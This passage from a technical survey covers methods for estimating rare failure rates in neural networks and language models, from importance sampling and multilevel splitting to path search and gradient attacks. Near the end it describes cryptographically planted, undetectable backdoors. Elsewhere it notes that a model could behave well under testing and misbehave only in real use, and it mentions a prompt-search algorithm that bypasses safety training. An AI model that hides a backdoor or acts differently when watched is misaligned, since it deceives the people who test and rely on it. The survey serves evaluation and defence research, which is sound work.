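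The best proposal draws only failures, in proportion to P. Every weight then equals p, so a single draw gives the exact answer. Testers have to approximate this proposal because building it exactly requires already knowing p.

A bad approximation can produce a wrong estimate that looks precise. Suppose a system has two separate failure regions, A and B, each with probability 10⁻⁶, so p is 2 × 10⁻⁶. The tester knows only about A and uses a proposal that lands in A half the time and in B once in 100 million draws. After 10,000 draws, about 5,000 have landed in A, each with a weight of 2 × 10⁻⁶, and the estimate is 10⁻⁶. This is half the true value, but the error calculated from the sample is only 1 per cent.

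Nearly every tester gets an estimate that is too low but looks precise. The estimate is still right on average, because about one run in 10,000 hits B. A failure in B has a weight of 100, which raises that run's estimate to 0.01, or 5,000 times the true value.

Bai, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Rare-Event Simulation for Neural Network and Random Forest Predictors*, warn about this problem and use a solver to avoid it. Their method assumes normally distributed inputs and a piecewise linear model, such as a ReLU network. It uses the same kind of binary variables as a mixed-integer verifier to find the most likely failing input. It then removes the half-space beyond this point, finds the most likely failure in what remains, and repeats until no failures are left. It samples from a proposal distribution that is an equal mixture of normal distributions centred on the points found. As the failure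 becomes rarer, the variance of this estimate relative to p² grows far more slowly than with plain sampling. The method needs a series of exact searches, so it is limited to networks that a solver can handle.

Importance sampling also becomes harder for inputs with more dimensions, because the weight of an input is usually a product of many ratios. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* describes the variance as growing roughly exponentially with the number of dimensions. For example, if a slight mismatch in each pixel raises the average squared weight by 10 per cent, 784 pixels raise it by a factor of about 10³².

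A proposal can find failures quickly and still give bad estimates of p. The one above finds a failure after two draws on average. In *Importance Sampling for Event Discovery via Guesswork*, Cohen (2026) treats finding a failure as a separate problem, in which the expected number of draws is one divided by the proposal's chance of drawing a failure. Many proposals can make this number small, so Cohen chooses among them by how likely the individual failures are under P. Suppose one failure region is a single input with probability 10⁻⁸, and another contains a million inputs with probability 10⁻¹² each. An estimate has to cover the second region because it has 100 times the total probability, but the most likely single failure is in the first.

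### The cross-entropy method and five-nines reliability

The *cross-entropy method* learns a proposal from the failures it has seen:

1. Start with Q equal to P.
2. Draw a batch of inputs from Q and run the system on them.
3. Keep the failures and give each one its weight, P/Q.
4. Shift Q towards the weighted distribution of these failures.
5. Repeat for several rounds, then use the final Q for importance sampling.

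The name comes from the measure of fit between Q and the ideal proposal.

*Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026) applies this method to language models. Five-nines reliability means being right 99.999 per cent of the time, so the failure probability p is 10⁻⁵. Plain sampling would need 10 million questions to estimate p within 10 per cent. The paper uses nine templates based on GSM8K, a set of school-level maths problems. Each template has blanks for names and numbers, and filling them in gives about 100,000 versions of the question. The model answers each version several times, and the version counts as a failure if the majority answer is wrong.

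They tested three fairly small models, and found that failures clustered around particular values:

- Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct had 86 per cent of its failures on one template when the question mentioned one cup of water. It converted the cup into teaspoons, which the question didn't call for.
- On another template, gpt-oss-20b had 82 per cent of its failures when a fraction was 2/7.
- Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite had 81 per cent of its failures on a third template when an area was 35, and it repeatedly got 35 × 43 wrong.

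A proposal that favours these values finds many more failures. With Gemini and the third template, Kim and colleagues needed 156 times fewer questions than plain sampling for an equally precise estimate, by far their best result. They report results for 17 combinations of model and template with the largest number of votes and the lightest correction towards uniform sampling. The median reduction in questions across these combinations is 4.6 times, and one combination shows no reduction.

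The saving also depends on the number of votes per question. It falls from a factor of 156 with 16 votes to 1.06 with four. Voting removes occasional errors and leaves the questions that a model consistently gets wrong, which are easier to target. The failure rate therefore describes a system that answers every question 16 times, which is not how most people use a language model.

The experiments don't quite reach five nines. The lowest failure rate that Kim and colleagues discuss for a successful estimate is 0.0254 per cent, about 25 times too high. Their version of the method leaves Q unchanged if a batch contains no failures, so plain sampling has to find the first ones. With p = 10⁻⁵ and their largest batch of 100,000 questions, the first batch contains one failure on average and has a 37 per cent chance of containing none. Where they saw no failures in a million samples, they could only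 put the rate below 0.00053 per cent. (This is higher than 3/n because they used a 99 per cent interval that allows for error in both directions.)

A simpler way to test these templates is to ask the model every version, since each template has only about 100,000. The researchers did this to see where the failures clustered. If a model gets the same questions wrong every time, asking every version gives the exact failure rate with fewer questions than their million-sample estimates. Importance sampling would be more useful for templates with billions of versions. The clustering is still valuable because it gives developers specific mistakes to fix.

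Kim and colleagues guard against huge weights by drawing 10 to 50 per cent of the final sample from P. At 10 per cent, no weight can exceed 10. In the example with regions A and B, a run that hits B once would then overestimate p by a factor of about 460 instead of 5,000. Most runs would still underestimate p, because 10,000 draws would have only about a 0.1 per cent chance of reaching B.

### Multilevel splitting

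Other versions of the cross-entropy method start from near misses when there are no failures to learn from. They need a numerical score for how close each test came to failing. *Multilevel splitting* also uses such a score, to break one rare event into a series of common ones.

Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, used it to measure how often small random changes to an input make a network fail. For a classifier, their score is the highest score of any wrong label minus the score of the right one, so a test fails when this is zero or more. Their main settings work as follows:

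1. Draw 10,000 inputs from the stated distribution.
2. Set a level that the top tenth of the inputs reach, and discard the rest.
3. Copy the survivors at random until there are 10,000 inputs again.
4. Move each copy by up to 1,000 small random steps, rejecting any step that takes it below the level. The rule for accepting steps also keeps the inputs in proportion to their original probabilities.
5. Repeat with a higher level until the level reaches zero, and multiply together the shares that survived each time.

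If p is 10⁻⁶, this takes six rounds, because 0.1⁶ = 10⁻⁶. Each round only has to estimate a probability of about 0.1.

The random steps take a lot of computation because the network has to run after each one to calculate the score. With these settings, a round takes 10 million runs, so six rounds take about 60 million. At p = 10⁻⁶, plain sampling needs 100 million runs for a 10 per cent error, so splitting saves little. At p = 10⁻¹², splitting takes about 120 million runs, while plain sampling would take 10¹⁴.

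Webb and colleagues tested splitting on 500 properties of a small network that predicts whether two cars will collide. Exact verifiers had already shown that 172 of the properties fail for some inputs and that the other 328 always hold. Plain sampling with 10 billion draws per property missed 8 of the 172 failures, while splitting found them all. Splitting typically took about three seconds per property, compared with three minutes for plain sampling. The two methods gave very similar estimates for the more common failures, which suggests that splitting had little bias in those cases.

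They also ran it on an image classifier with about two million parameters, far larger than the networks that exact solvers could handle at the time. Each estimate took between 5 and 15 minutes. The results again matched plain sampling wherever failures were common enough to check.

When no failure exists, the level never reaches zero, so the search stops once its estimate of the failure probability falls below a chosen minimum. In one experiment, this minimum was e⁻²⁵⁰, or about 10⁻¹⁰⁹. Even an estimate this small does not prove that no failure exists. Webb and colleagues say that the method can miss failures in a region whose probability is below the minimum, and may be unsuitable when an adversary chooses the inputs.

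Some systems return only pass or fail, so splitting has no score to guide it. *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* instead fits a statistical model that predicts the chance of failure at untested inputs. It then runs tests where the model is uncertain, along the predicted edge of a failure region, and inside the region. The main application was a runway-detection network, with test images generated from two numbers, the angle of approach and the distance to the runway. With so few inputs, a small number of tests can reveal the shape of a failure region, but this would be much harder with thousands of independent pixels.

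### Rare outputs of language models

These methods are harder to use on text, because a tester can't change a word by a tiny amount. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) tried to estimate how often a random input makes a particular token the model's top choice. They used transformers with one, two and four layers, and eight input distributions, including hexadecimal strings, Python code, English words and Spanish text. The tokens in each input were sampled independently, so most inputs were nonsense.

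For each model and distribution, they ran about 4.3 billion random inputs to estimate the true probabilities. They then chose 256 target tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵, and gave each estimator a budget of 65,536 model runs. Plain sampling would usually not produce a given target token even once within that budget. The estimates of the true probabilities are themselves rough for the rarest tokens, because a token with probability 10⁻⁹ appears only about four times in 4.3 billion runs.

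They compared four estimators:

- *Independent token gradient importance sampling* uses gradients to find tokens that raise the target's score, and makes those tokens more likely at each position.
- *Metropolis–Hastings importance sampling* changes one token at a time in a random walk towards inputs with high target scores. It also uses gradients, and can find combinations of tokens that work only together.
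- *Quadratic logit decomposition* (QLD) splits the activations just before the output into two parts and treats the parts as independent.
- *Gaussian logit difference* fits a bell curve to the gap between the target's score and the highest score.

QLD gets more information from a small sample by recombining parts of activations from different inputs. Suppose a rare output requires unusual values in both parts of the activation, and each unusual value occurs once in 10,000 inputs. In 65,536 runs, each appears about six or seven times, but the two probably never appear together. Pairing every first part with every second part gives 4.3 billion combinations, about 43 of which produce the output. The estimated probability is therefore 10⁻⁸, which is correct if the two parts are independent.

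The two importance-sampling methods did best. Of these, the gradient method, which treats positions independently, did better on the smaller models, and the random walk did better on the larger ones, perhaps because interactions between tokens matter more in larger models. QLD came next, and the bell-curve method was barely better than guessing the same value for every token.

This ranking depends on how the estimates are scored. Wu and Hilton used a loss that penalizes underestimates more than overestimates. An estimate ten times too low has a loss of 6.7, while one ten times too high has a loss of 1.4. An estimate of zero has an infinite loss, so they adjusted each method's results with a formula fitted to the true probabilities of other tokens. In practice, a tester wouldn't know those probabilities.

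Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, reran the comparison with a loss that stays finite at zero, so no adjustment is needed. They found that the importance-sampling methods often returned zero for the rarest tokens because the search found no input that produced them. QLD avoided this but tended to overestimate.

They also introduced a form of multilevel splitting that moves through the model's final activations instead of its text. When the loss treated errors in both directions about equally, the new method beat the alternatives on the one-layer and four-layer models and roughly tied with QLD on the two-layer one. When the loss penalized underestimates much more heavily, QLD did better than the new method because QLD tended to overestimate. That may be a good reason to prefer QLD for a safety audit, although a method that always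 reports a high risk is not much use either.

Neither method gives the tester a failing input. The new method generates activations that resemble real ones, but there may be no text that produces them. It also relies on a fitted distribution of activations, which Parulekar and Liu blame for some severe underestimates, especially on hexadecimal strings.

Wu and Hilton are interested in estimates from activations partly because they could give the probability of a failure even when no search can find one. Their example is a network that computes SHA-256, a standard function that scrambles its input into 256 bits. Nobody knows a practical way to find an input that gives a chosen output, but the outputs behave as if they were random, so each should have a probability of about 2⁻²⁵⁶.

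Parulekar and Liu describe a 2026 method by Wu and colleagues that doesn't sample inputs. It starts with a formula for the input distribution and calculates how each layer changes the distribution's *cumulants*, a series of summary statistics that begins with the mean and variance. This can work better than plain sampling, including on rare events. So far the method applies to wide networks with random weights and normally distributed inputs. Training gives a network structure that random weights lack, so it's unclear how well the method would work on a trained language model.

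The methods covered here need different kinds of access to the system:

| Method | What it needs |
|---|---|
| Plain sampling | pass or fail |
| Importance sampling with a given proposal | pass or fail, and the weight of each input |
| Cross-entropy method | as above, and either some early failures or a score |
| Multilevel splitting on inputs | a score calculated from the output |
| Wu and Hilton's importance sampling | gradients |
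| QLD, and splitting on activations | final activations and output weights |
| Bai and colleagues' proposal | all weights, and a solver |

### From single tokens to whole answers

A single token is rarely a serious failure by itself. Other researchers estimate the chance that a model gives a rare kind of complete answer to a fixed prompt. The randomness comes from the model's choice of words instead of the input. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) expresses the probability of an answer as the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Its method repeatedly alters complete answers, favouring those closer to the rare behaviour. Parulekar and Liu also describe a 2026 method by Angell and colleagues that changes a model's activations to make harmful answers more common. It then weights those answers to estimate how often the original model would give them.

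*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026) uses a method related to multilevel splitting, which copies promising answers while the model is still generating them. For one story opening, plain sampling put the probability of the rare event at 4.39 × 10⁻⁵. Eight versions of the method that measure progress from the model's activations gave average estimates between 2.8 × 10⁻⁵ and 4.9 × 10⁻⁵. The averages are reasonable, but the reported spread for each version is larger than its estimate, and up to 10 per cent of runs returned zero. A tester would therefore have to average many runs to get a dependable estimate.

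Jones and colleagues (2025) instead extrapolate from a smaller test to a much larger deployment. According to Parulekar and Liu, they measure each query's *elicitation probability*, the chance that the model shows the behaviour when answering it. They then use extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample, to forecast how the risk grows with the number of queries.

Suppose the highest elicitation probability is typically 10⁻⁹ among 10 queries, 10⁻⁷·⁵ among 100, and 10⁻⁶ among 1,000. Each tenfold increase in queries raises it by a factor of about 32. If this trend continues, the worst query in a million would have an elicitation probability of about 3 per cent, even though the behaviour almost certainly never appeared in the test. For a specific output, the tester can calculate these probabilities directly by multiplying the token probabilities.

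This can reveal a growing risk long before the first failure. It works only if the larger deployment has the same distribution of queries and the trend continues. If one query in a million contains a phrase that triggers the behaviour through a different mechanism, the first thousand queries will probably show no sign of that mechanism.

### Failures that sampling can't rule out

A bound such as 3/n applies only to the distribution that the tester sampled, though it can carry over to one that is similar enough. If no input is more than 100 times as likely in use as in testing, the failure probability in use is at most 100 times as high. A million tests without a failure would then put it below 0.03 per cent. If users can send inputs that the test distribution never produces, the tests give no bound on the failure probability in use. An attacker who knows one failing input can also send it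 every time, however rare it was in testing.

Another weakness of sampling with a score is that the score must rise before the system fails. In the two-neuron network, the output y is exactly 1 on nearly half the input square, higher on nearly all of the rest, and below 0 only near one corner. If the tester uses −y as the score, splitting discards the inputs with higher outputs, and nearly all the remaining inputs have the same score. The cutoff for the top tenth then stays the same, so the search makes no progress. The theory behind splitting assumes that scores vary continuously, which rules out such ties.

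The second neuron's pre-activation, x₁ + x₂ − 1.98, would be a much better score because it rises steadily towards the corner even while the output stays flat. A tester who can see inside the network may therefore find a warning that is missing from the outputs. However, if a network checks its input against a secret code, even the internal values may give no useful hint until the whole code is right.

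Rare failures are even harder to estimate in a system that behaves differently when tested. Wu and Hilton note that a model could look for signs that it is being tested and misbehave only in real use. Even a million tests, if recognisable as tests, would then provide almost no evidence about its behaviour after release. They suggest sampling from a distribution broad enough to give every possible real input some probability, then estimating the chance of a catastrophic output. This distribution would include the dangerous inputs, but they may be so rare that no sampler ever draws one. The definition of a catastrophe would also have to be strict enough that the model couldn't meet it by accident on a nonsense input. Their experiments, with single tokens and models of at most four layers, are much simpler than such a test would be.

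## When path search beats sampling

If a random input triggers a failure with probability p, a tester who samples inputs needs 1/p runs on average to see the first failure, so a rare enough failure will usually take more runs than the tester has time for. How long path search takes doesn't depend directly on p, but each test takes longer because a solver has to calculate the input. In *A Probabilistic Analysis of the Efficiency of Automated Software Testing*, Böhme and Paul (2015) worked out how much longer each test can take before random testing becomes the better choice, even over a perfect systematic method.

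### The price of a perfect test

Their model divides a program's inputs into k partitions. Within each partition, either every input passes or every input fails with the same error. Random testing draws inputs uniformly and takes one unit of time per test. It may test a large partition many times and never reach a small one. The systematic method takes c units of time per test, but each test uses an input from a randomly chosen partition it hasn't tried before, so it finds every error after k tests.

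No real tool is this good, because knowing the partitions would mean knowing which inputs fail together. The model also keeps c constant, although real tools usually slow down as they run out of easy paths. Both assumptions favour the systematic method. The random order puts it at a disadvantage, because a real tool might be able to try suspicious partitions first. Böhme and Paul also assume that the set of inputs is finite and that the same input always gives the same result.

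They consider two goals. The first is to test partitions that together contain a share x of all inputs. If all of those tests pass, the program is correct on at least that share. The systematic method can reach this goal first only if

c < 1/(e·x·(1 − x)), approximately, where e ≈ 2.718.

For x = 90 per cent the limit is about 4.1, so if a random test takes 10 milliseconds, a systematic test has to take less than 41 milliseconds. The limit is higher than the actual break-even point. For x = 99 per cent the limit is 37, but in Böhme and Paul's simulations random testing was already faster once c exceeded 7.

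The second goal is to find as many errors as possible in a fixed time. If the time is enough for n random tests, and the smallest failing partition has probability q, the systematic method can keep up only if

c ≤ (n/k) / (1 − (1 − q)ⁿ).

Böhme and Paul apply the formula to a program with a million paths, the least likely of which has probability 10⁻⁸. The tester wants to run as many paths as possible in an hour, and a random test takes 10 milliseconds. The formula gives c ≈ 100, so symbolic execution is worth using only if it takes less than about a second per test. When n is far below 1/q, as it is here, the formula reduces to k·c ≤ 1/q. The left side is the time it takes to try every partition once, and the right side is the average time random testing takes to hit the smallest failing one.

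Systematic testing does best when partitions differ greatly in size. One simulation had 1,000 partitions, most of which each contained less than a millionth of the inputs. Random testing found fewer than 3 of the 20 errors in 10,000 tests, and a systematic method could match random testing even if each of its tests took 100 times as long.

Böhme and Paul, in *On the Efficiency of Automated Testing*, the 2014 version of their analysis, add that if c grows with program size, random testing is always more efficient beyond some size. This is a serious problem for path search on neural networks. The time for a forward run grows roughly in proportion to the number of weights, while the time to solve a linear program usually grows faster. Graphics cards widen the gap because they can run thousands of inputs through the network at once but speed up a solver much less.

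### The break-even point for a network

Böhme and Paul leave out searches that stop at the first failing input, but the same reasoning gives a simple rule for them. Suppose a solver call takes as long as c forward runs, and the search needs m calls to reach a failure. Path search is cheaper than sampling when

m·c < 1/p.

With c = 10⁵ and m = 10³, the break-even point is p = 10⁻⁸. Path search takes less computation than sampling only for failures rarer than this.

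The two-neuron network from earlier fails only near the corner (1, 1), with a probability of about 1.1 × 10⁻⁴ under uniform inputs, so sampling needs about 9,000 runs. The path search took three solver calls. A forward run of this network takes only a few multiplications, so c = 10⁵ is a reasonable guess. Path search then takes as much compute as 300,000 runs, over 30 times as much as sampling.

The second neuron is active in the corner where x₁ + x₂ is above 1.98, which is 0.02 below the maximum. If the corner's width shrinks from 0.02 to 0.00002, raising the neuron's weight from 200 to 200,000 keeps the output at (1, 1) at −3. The failure probability then falls to about 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰, and sampling needs about 9 billion runs. The linear programs have the same variables and constraints as before, and only the numbers in them change, so path search still takes as much computation as about 300,000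 runs. That is some 30,000 times less than sampling. The two methods take the same amount of computation when the corner is about 0.0034 wide.

Solver tolerance limits how small the corner can be. Solvers typically accept answers that violate a constraint by about a millionth, which is already a twentieth of the new width.

Real inputs are also discrete. If x₁ and x₂ were pixels with 256 possible values each, there would be only 65,536 inputs, and exactly one of them, (1, 1), would fail in the shrunken network. Trying them all would take less time than a single solver call. The number of possible inputs therefore sets another limit on m·c, however rare the failure is under a continuous distribution. This limit matters for another version of *Influence-Guided Concolic Testing of Transformer Robustness*, in which PyCT changed the label in 300 of 500 attacks on a single colour value, while a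 black-box evolutionary search succeeded in 75. There are only 256 possible values to try, so the solver beats brute force only if m·c is below 256.

### When one neuron isn't enough

The shrunken network is the best case for path search because a single neuron separates the failures from everything else. The tester needs only one flip to reach the right region and has only two neurons to choose from. With 100 hidden neurons and no hint about which one matters, the search might need 100 flips, which still takes little compute.

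The computation needed rises quickly if a failure requires several neurons to flip together. The figures in the table are for 100 neurons, c = 10⁵ and a search that may have to try every combination.

| Neurons that must flip | Combinations | Break-even p |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 10⁻⁷ |
| 2 | 4,950 | 2 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 3 | 161,700 | 6 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| 5 | 75 million | 1.3 × 10⁻¹³ |

Suppose the failure needs five neurons to be active, and each is active on 1 per cent of inputs, independently of the others. Then p is 10⁻¹⁰, which is above the break-even point, so sampling takes less compute. If a single neuron isolates a failure with the same probability, path search takes about a thousandth of the compute that sampling does. Path search therefore beats sampling only when failures are both rare and a few branches away.

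A good ranking of neurons can help, and a complete verifier can rule out many combinations with one bound. But the table also leaves out some of the work, because flipping one neuron often changes others in later layers, and some flips are possible only after others.

A failure can also spread across many regions. This doesn't affect sampling, which depends only on the total failure probability, but path search has to find one of the failing regions. If r of k regions contain failures and the search tries regions in random order, it needs (k + 1)/(r + 1) attempts on average. With a billion regions and 1,000 failing ones, that is about a million solver calls. If each call takes as much compute as 10⁵ samples (c = 10⁵), path search takes less compute than sampling only when the total failure probability is below 10⁻¹¹.

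The same spread makes it harder to stop testing. To find every failing region instead of just the first, the tester has to make all billion calls or use bounds that rule out large groups of regions at once.

### Gradient search

Gradient search is an alternative to both sampling and path search. It uses the network's weights, as path search does, but never builds a path condition. One step moves every input slightly in the direction that worsens the network's output, and typically takes about as much computation as three forward runs, even for a network with 100,000 inputs.

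For many networks, gradient descent is enough to find an adversarial example. *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations* (Daniely and Schacham, 2020) studies ReLU networks with random weights whose layers get narrower from input to output. It proves that, for most such networks and most inputs, an adversarial example lies within a distance proportional to the input's length divided by √d, where d is the number of inputs (√d is 28 for a 784-pixel image), and that gradient descent with small enough steps will find it. The theorem doesn't directly cover trained networks, since their weights aren't random, but it fits the common experience that gradient attacks work easily on networks without special protection.

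The two-neuron network shows how gradient search can fail. At the seed (0.6, 0.3) the output is 1 + x₁ − x₂, so the search lowers x₁ and raises x₂ until both equal 0.45. The output is 1 there and flat beyond that point, so the gradient is zero and the search stops far from the failing corner.

Restarting from random points doesn't help much. These steps leave x₁ + x₂ unchanged, so a run succeeds only if it starts where the second neuron is already active. Finding such a start takes 5,000 restarts on average, compared with 9,000 draws for plain sampling, and in the shrunken network it takes 5 billion restarts.

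As with splitting, the second neuron's pre-activation is a better guide than the output. Following the pre-activation's gradient from the seed reaches (1, 1), where both versions of the network fail, in a few steps and without a solver. So the example shows the value of choosing a neuron to target more than the value of solving path constraints.

The linear program for a single flip gives no more information about the neuron's slope than the gradient does. While the earlier layers keep their signs, the neuron's pre-activation is a linear function of the inputs. If its gradient is zero, the pre-activation is constant, so neither method can flip the neuron without first changing an earlier one. The solver's advantage is that it can satisfy many conditions at once and can prove that a combination of them is impossible.

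Experiments with exact solvers show how many failures a gradient attack misses. *Projected gradient descent* (PGD) is a standard attack that moves the image back inside the permitted range after every step. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (2017) compares PGD with an exact solver on the MNIST test images. The table covers four networks with the same design, each trained to resist a different amount of change. The solver reached a definite answer for every image, so the true number of failures is known. The last column excludes images that the network mislabelled before any change.

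| Largest change per pixel (0 to 1 scale) | Wrong with no change | Wrong after PGD | Wrong after exact search | Share of attackable images PGD found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.89% | 4.11% | 4.38% | 89% |
| 0.2 | 4.23% | 9.54% | 10.68% | 82% |
| 0.3 | 11.40% | 22.70% | 25.79% | 79% |
| 0.4 | 26.13% | 39.22% | 48.98% | 57% |

The exact search took an average of between 3.5 and 7.3 seconds per image on eight processors. PGD missed images most often when the smallest change that would fool the network was close to the limit. In that case, only a tiny part of the permitted range fools the network, and few starting points lead there.

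These networks were trained to be easy to verify, which helps the solver. On a network of the same size trained against PGD instead, the solver took an average of 136 seconds per image and left some images unsettled. More restarts or a better gradient attack would also have found some of the missed failures. Still, a tester who relied on this attack alone would have badly overestimated the robustness of the last network.

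Another line of work searches linear regions directly. Within one region, finding the closest misclassified input is a convex problem, which a solver can handle well. *A randomized gradient-free attack on ReLU networks* (Croce and Hein, 2018) builds an attack on this idea and compares it with the Carlini–Wagner attack, considered at the time the best gradient method for finding small changes. The new attack did better in 17 of 18 experiments, by up to 9 per cent. This modest gain matters mainly for images that just escape the gradient attack. *Scaling up the randomized gradient-free adversarial attack reveals overestimation of robustness* (Croce, Rauber and Hein, 2019) extends the attack to large networks. It reports that the share of images still classified correctly was similar to or significantly smaller than under PGD or Carlini–Wagner.

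This is better evidence for using a network's regions than the concolic experiments provide, because the competing method also uses the network's weights. It supports solving within well-chosen regions, but doesn't show that a tester should work through the regions systematically.

Transformers create another kind of flat area. If one attention score exceeds the others by 20, the softmax gives it a weight of about 0.999999998, which single-precision arithmetic rounds to 1. The calculated gradient of that weight is then exactly zero. Hong and colleagues cite work by Jain and Dutta showing that attention can hide gradients in this way. PyCT can still negate the comparison between two scores, but its formulas treat the weights as constants, so they also miss how changes in the weights affect later parts of the network.

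Gradient search on text has to choose among whole tokens. For importance sampling, Wu and Hilton use a random walk with steps based on Greedy Coordinate Gradient, an algorithm for finding prompts that bypass a language model's safety training. That algorithm runs on models far beyond what any solver can handle, but Wu and Hilton expect their estimators to return zero when failing inputs are hard to find.

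### Sampling first and solving later

A tester usually knows neither p nor m before testing begins, so can't use the break-even formula to choose a method. Böhme and Paul suggest starting with random tests and switching to path search when discoveries become too slow. If random tests have found j of k equal partitions, finding another takes k/(k − j) random tests on average. The tester should switch when this exceeds c. With 1,000 partitions and c = 5, that happens after 800 discoveries.

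A hybrid that switches between sampling and path search provably finds any given number of partitions at least as fast, on average, as either method alone, if the tester can predict the next discovery and switching is free. In simulations that instead used the time since the last discovery to decide when to switch, the hybrid did about as well as the better method or outperformed both.

A tester looking for a single failure can use the cruder rule of sampling for as long as the path search would probably take, then switching to the path search. This takes at most twice as long as the path search alone. With m = 10³ and c = 10⁵, the tester would draw 100 million samples before switching, which gives a 95 per cent chance of finding any failure with p above about 3 × 10⁻⁸.

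*Hybrid fuzzing* applies the same principle to ordinary software. A fuzzer makes random changes to input files and keeps the files that reach new code. It gets through loose checks quickly but gets stuck on specific ones, such as whether a field equals 780,234. When the fuzzer stops making progress, *Driller*, which Nick Stephens and colleagues introduced in 2016, uses concolic execution to solve for an input that passes the check, then hands that input back to the fuzzer. On 126 programs from a US government hacking contest, concolic execution alone crashed 16, fuzzing alone 68, and Driller 77.

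*QSYM*, by Insu Yun and colleagues (2018), reduces the time path search takes to generate each test. It builds path conditions much faster than earlier tools, and when a full condition is too hard to solve, it solves only the last part and lets the fuzzer check the result. It found 13 new bugs in eight widely used programs, some of which Google had already fuzzed extensively.

Neural-network verifiers often work in a similar way, with a gradient attack in place of the fuzzer. The attack finds the easy counterexamples, and an exact search then checks the remaining inputs. In the mixed-integer experiments, on the network tested with changes of up to 0.4, the gradient attack PGD leaves 6,078 of the 10,000 test images correctly labelled. Running the solver on those images would take about eight and a half hours at its average speed and find another 976 failures, or one every half minute. If PGD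 had found nearly all the failures, the same solver time would mostly produce proofs that no failure exists.

Bai and colleagues reverse the order, solving first and sampling afterwards. Their method handles plain ReLU networks, convolutional and pooling layers, and random forests, which combine many decision trees.

Unlike Driller, none of these neural hybrids returns to sampling each time the solver gets past an obstacle. That approach would suit a failure region that is hard to reach but easy to explore. In the shrunken network, for example, the solver's input (1, 0.99998) is on the edge of the corner, and 28 per cent of the inputs in the small square at that corner fail, as in the original network.

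### Measuring the failing regions

Path analysis can also compute the failure probability p. *Probabilistic symbolic execution*, which Jaco Geldenhuys, Matthew Dwyer and Willem Visser introduced in 2012, counts the inputs that satisfy each path condition. If inputs are uniformly distributed, p is the total count for the failing paths divided by the number of possible inputs. For the short program at the start, this gives exactly 2⁻³².

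For a ReLU network with continuous inputs, the equivalent of counting is measuring volume. In the two-neuron network, the failing inputs form a triangle in each of two linear regions:

| Pattern | Corners of the failing triangle | Area |
|---|---|---|
| active, active | (1, 1), (1, 0.98507), (0.9925, 0.9925) | 0.0000560 |
| inactive, active | (1, 1), (0.985, 1), (0.9925, 0.9925) | 0.0000563 |

The total is 0.000112, with no sampling error. The shrunken network needs the same two calculations, but sampling would take about 900 billion runs to estimate its p to within 10 per cent.

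The volume of a failing region is harder to calculate with many inputs than with two, even if the region is just a cube cut by a single flat surface. The standard exact formula for that shape adds up a term for each corner on one side of the cut. A cube has 2ᵈ corners in d dimensions, which is 32 for the five inputs of ACAS Xu but about 10²³⁶ for an MNIST image. Randomised methods can approximate the volume much faster, but they reintroduce sampling error, and the tester has to repeat the calculation for every failing region.

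Teodora Baluta and colleagues avoided computing volumes in *Quantitative Verification of Neural Networks and Its Security Applications* (2019) by using networks whose weights and activations are all +1 or −1. They translate the network into a logical formula and estimate how many inputs satisfy it, with a guarantee on the error. Their tool, NPAQ, handled networks with one to three hidden layers of 20 to 200 neurons. For larger networks, the group later turned to a method that samples the network as a black box and tests whether p is above a chosen threshold.

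A tester who needs only an upper limit on p can do much less work. If a verifier proves that a set of inputs is safe, p can't exceed the probability of everything outside that set. In the original two-neuron network, one bound shows that failures require x₁ + x₂ to be above 1.98, so p is at most 0.0002. That is less than twice its true value, and finding it doesn't require examining any failures. To bound p by 10⁻⁶, however, the verifier has to prove that 99.9999 per cent of the distribution is safe, and most proofs for image networks cover only tiny areas around individual images.

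### Planted failures

Some networks have failures that no practical search can find. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues show how to plant such failures using a *digital signature*, a string of bits that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check.

A dishonest developer can build a digital signature check into a network so that it behaves normally unless part of its input contains a valid signature for the rest, in which case it gives whatever answer the developer chose. Finding such an input without the secret key requires forging a signature, which cryptographers believe would take impractically long.

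None of the methods discussed here is likely to find a failure that is triggered only by an input with a valid cryptographic signature. Random inputs almost never contain one, and gradients and near-miss scores don't help because a well-designed check gives no useful sign that an input is nearly right. A tester can write down the condition for the path that leads to the failure, but no known solver could find an input that satisfies it in a reasonable time.

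Someone who reads the weights might notice that the network contains a signature check. Goldwasser and colleagues also show how to hide a backdoor in some simple kinds of network, even from a tester who has all the weights. Both results rest on standard but unproven assumptions in cryptography. They concern failures planted on purpose and are not evidence that ordinary training produces anything similar.
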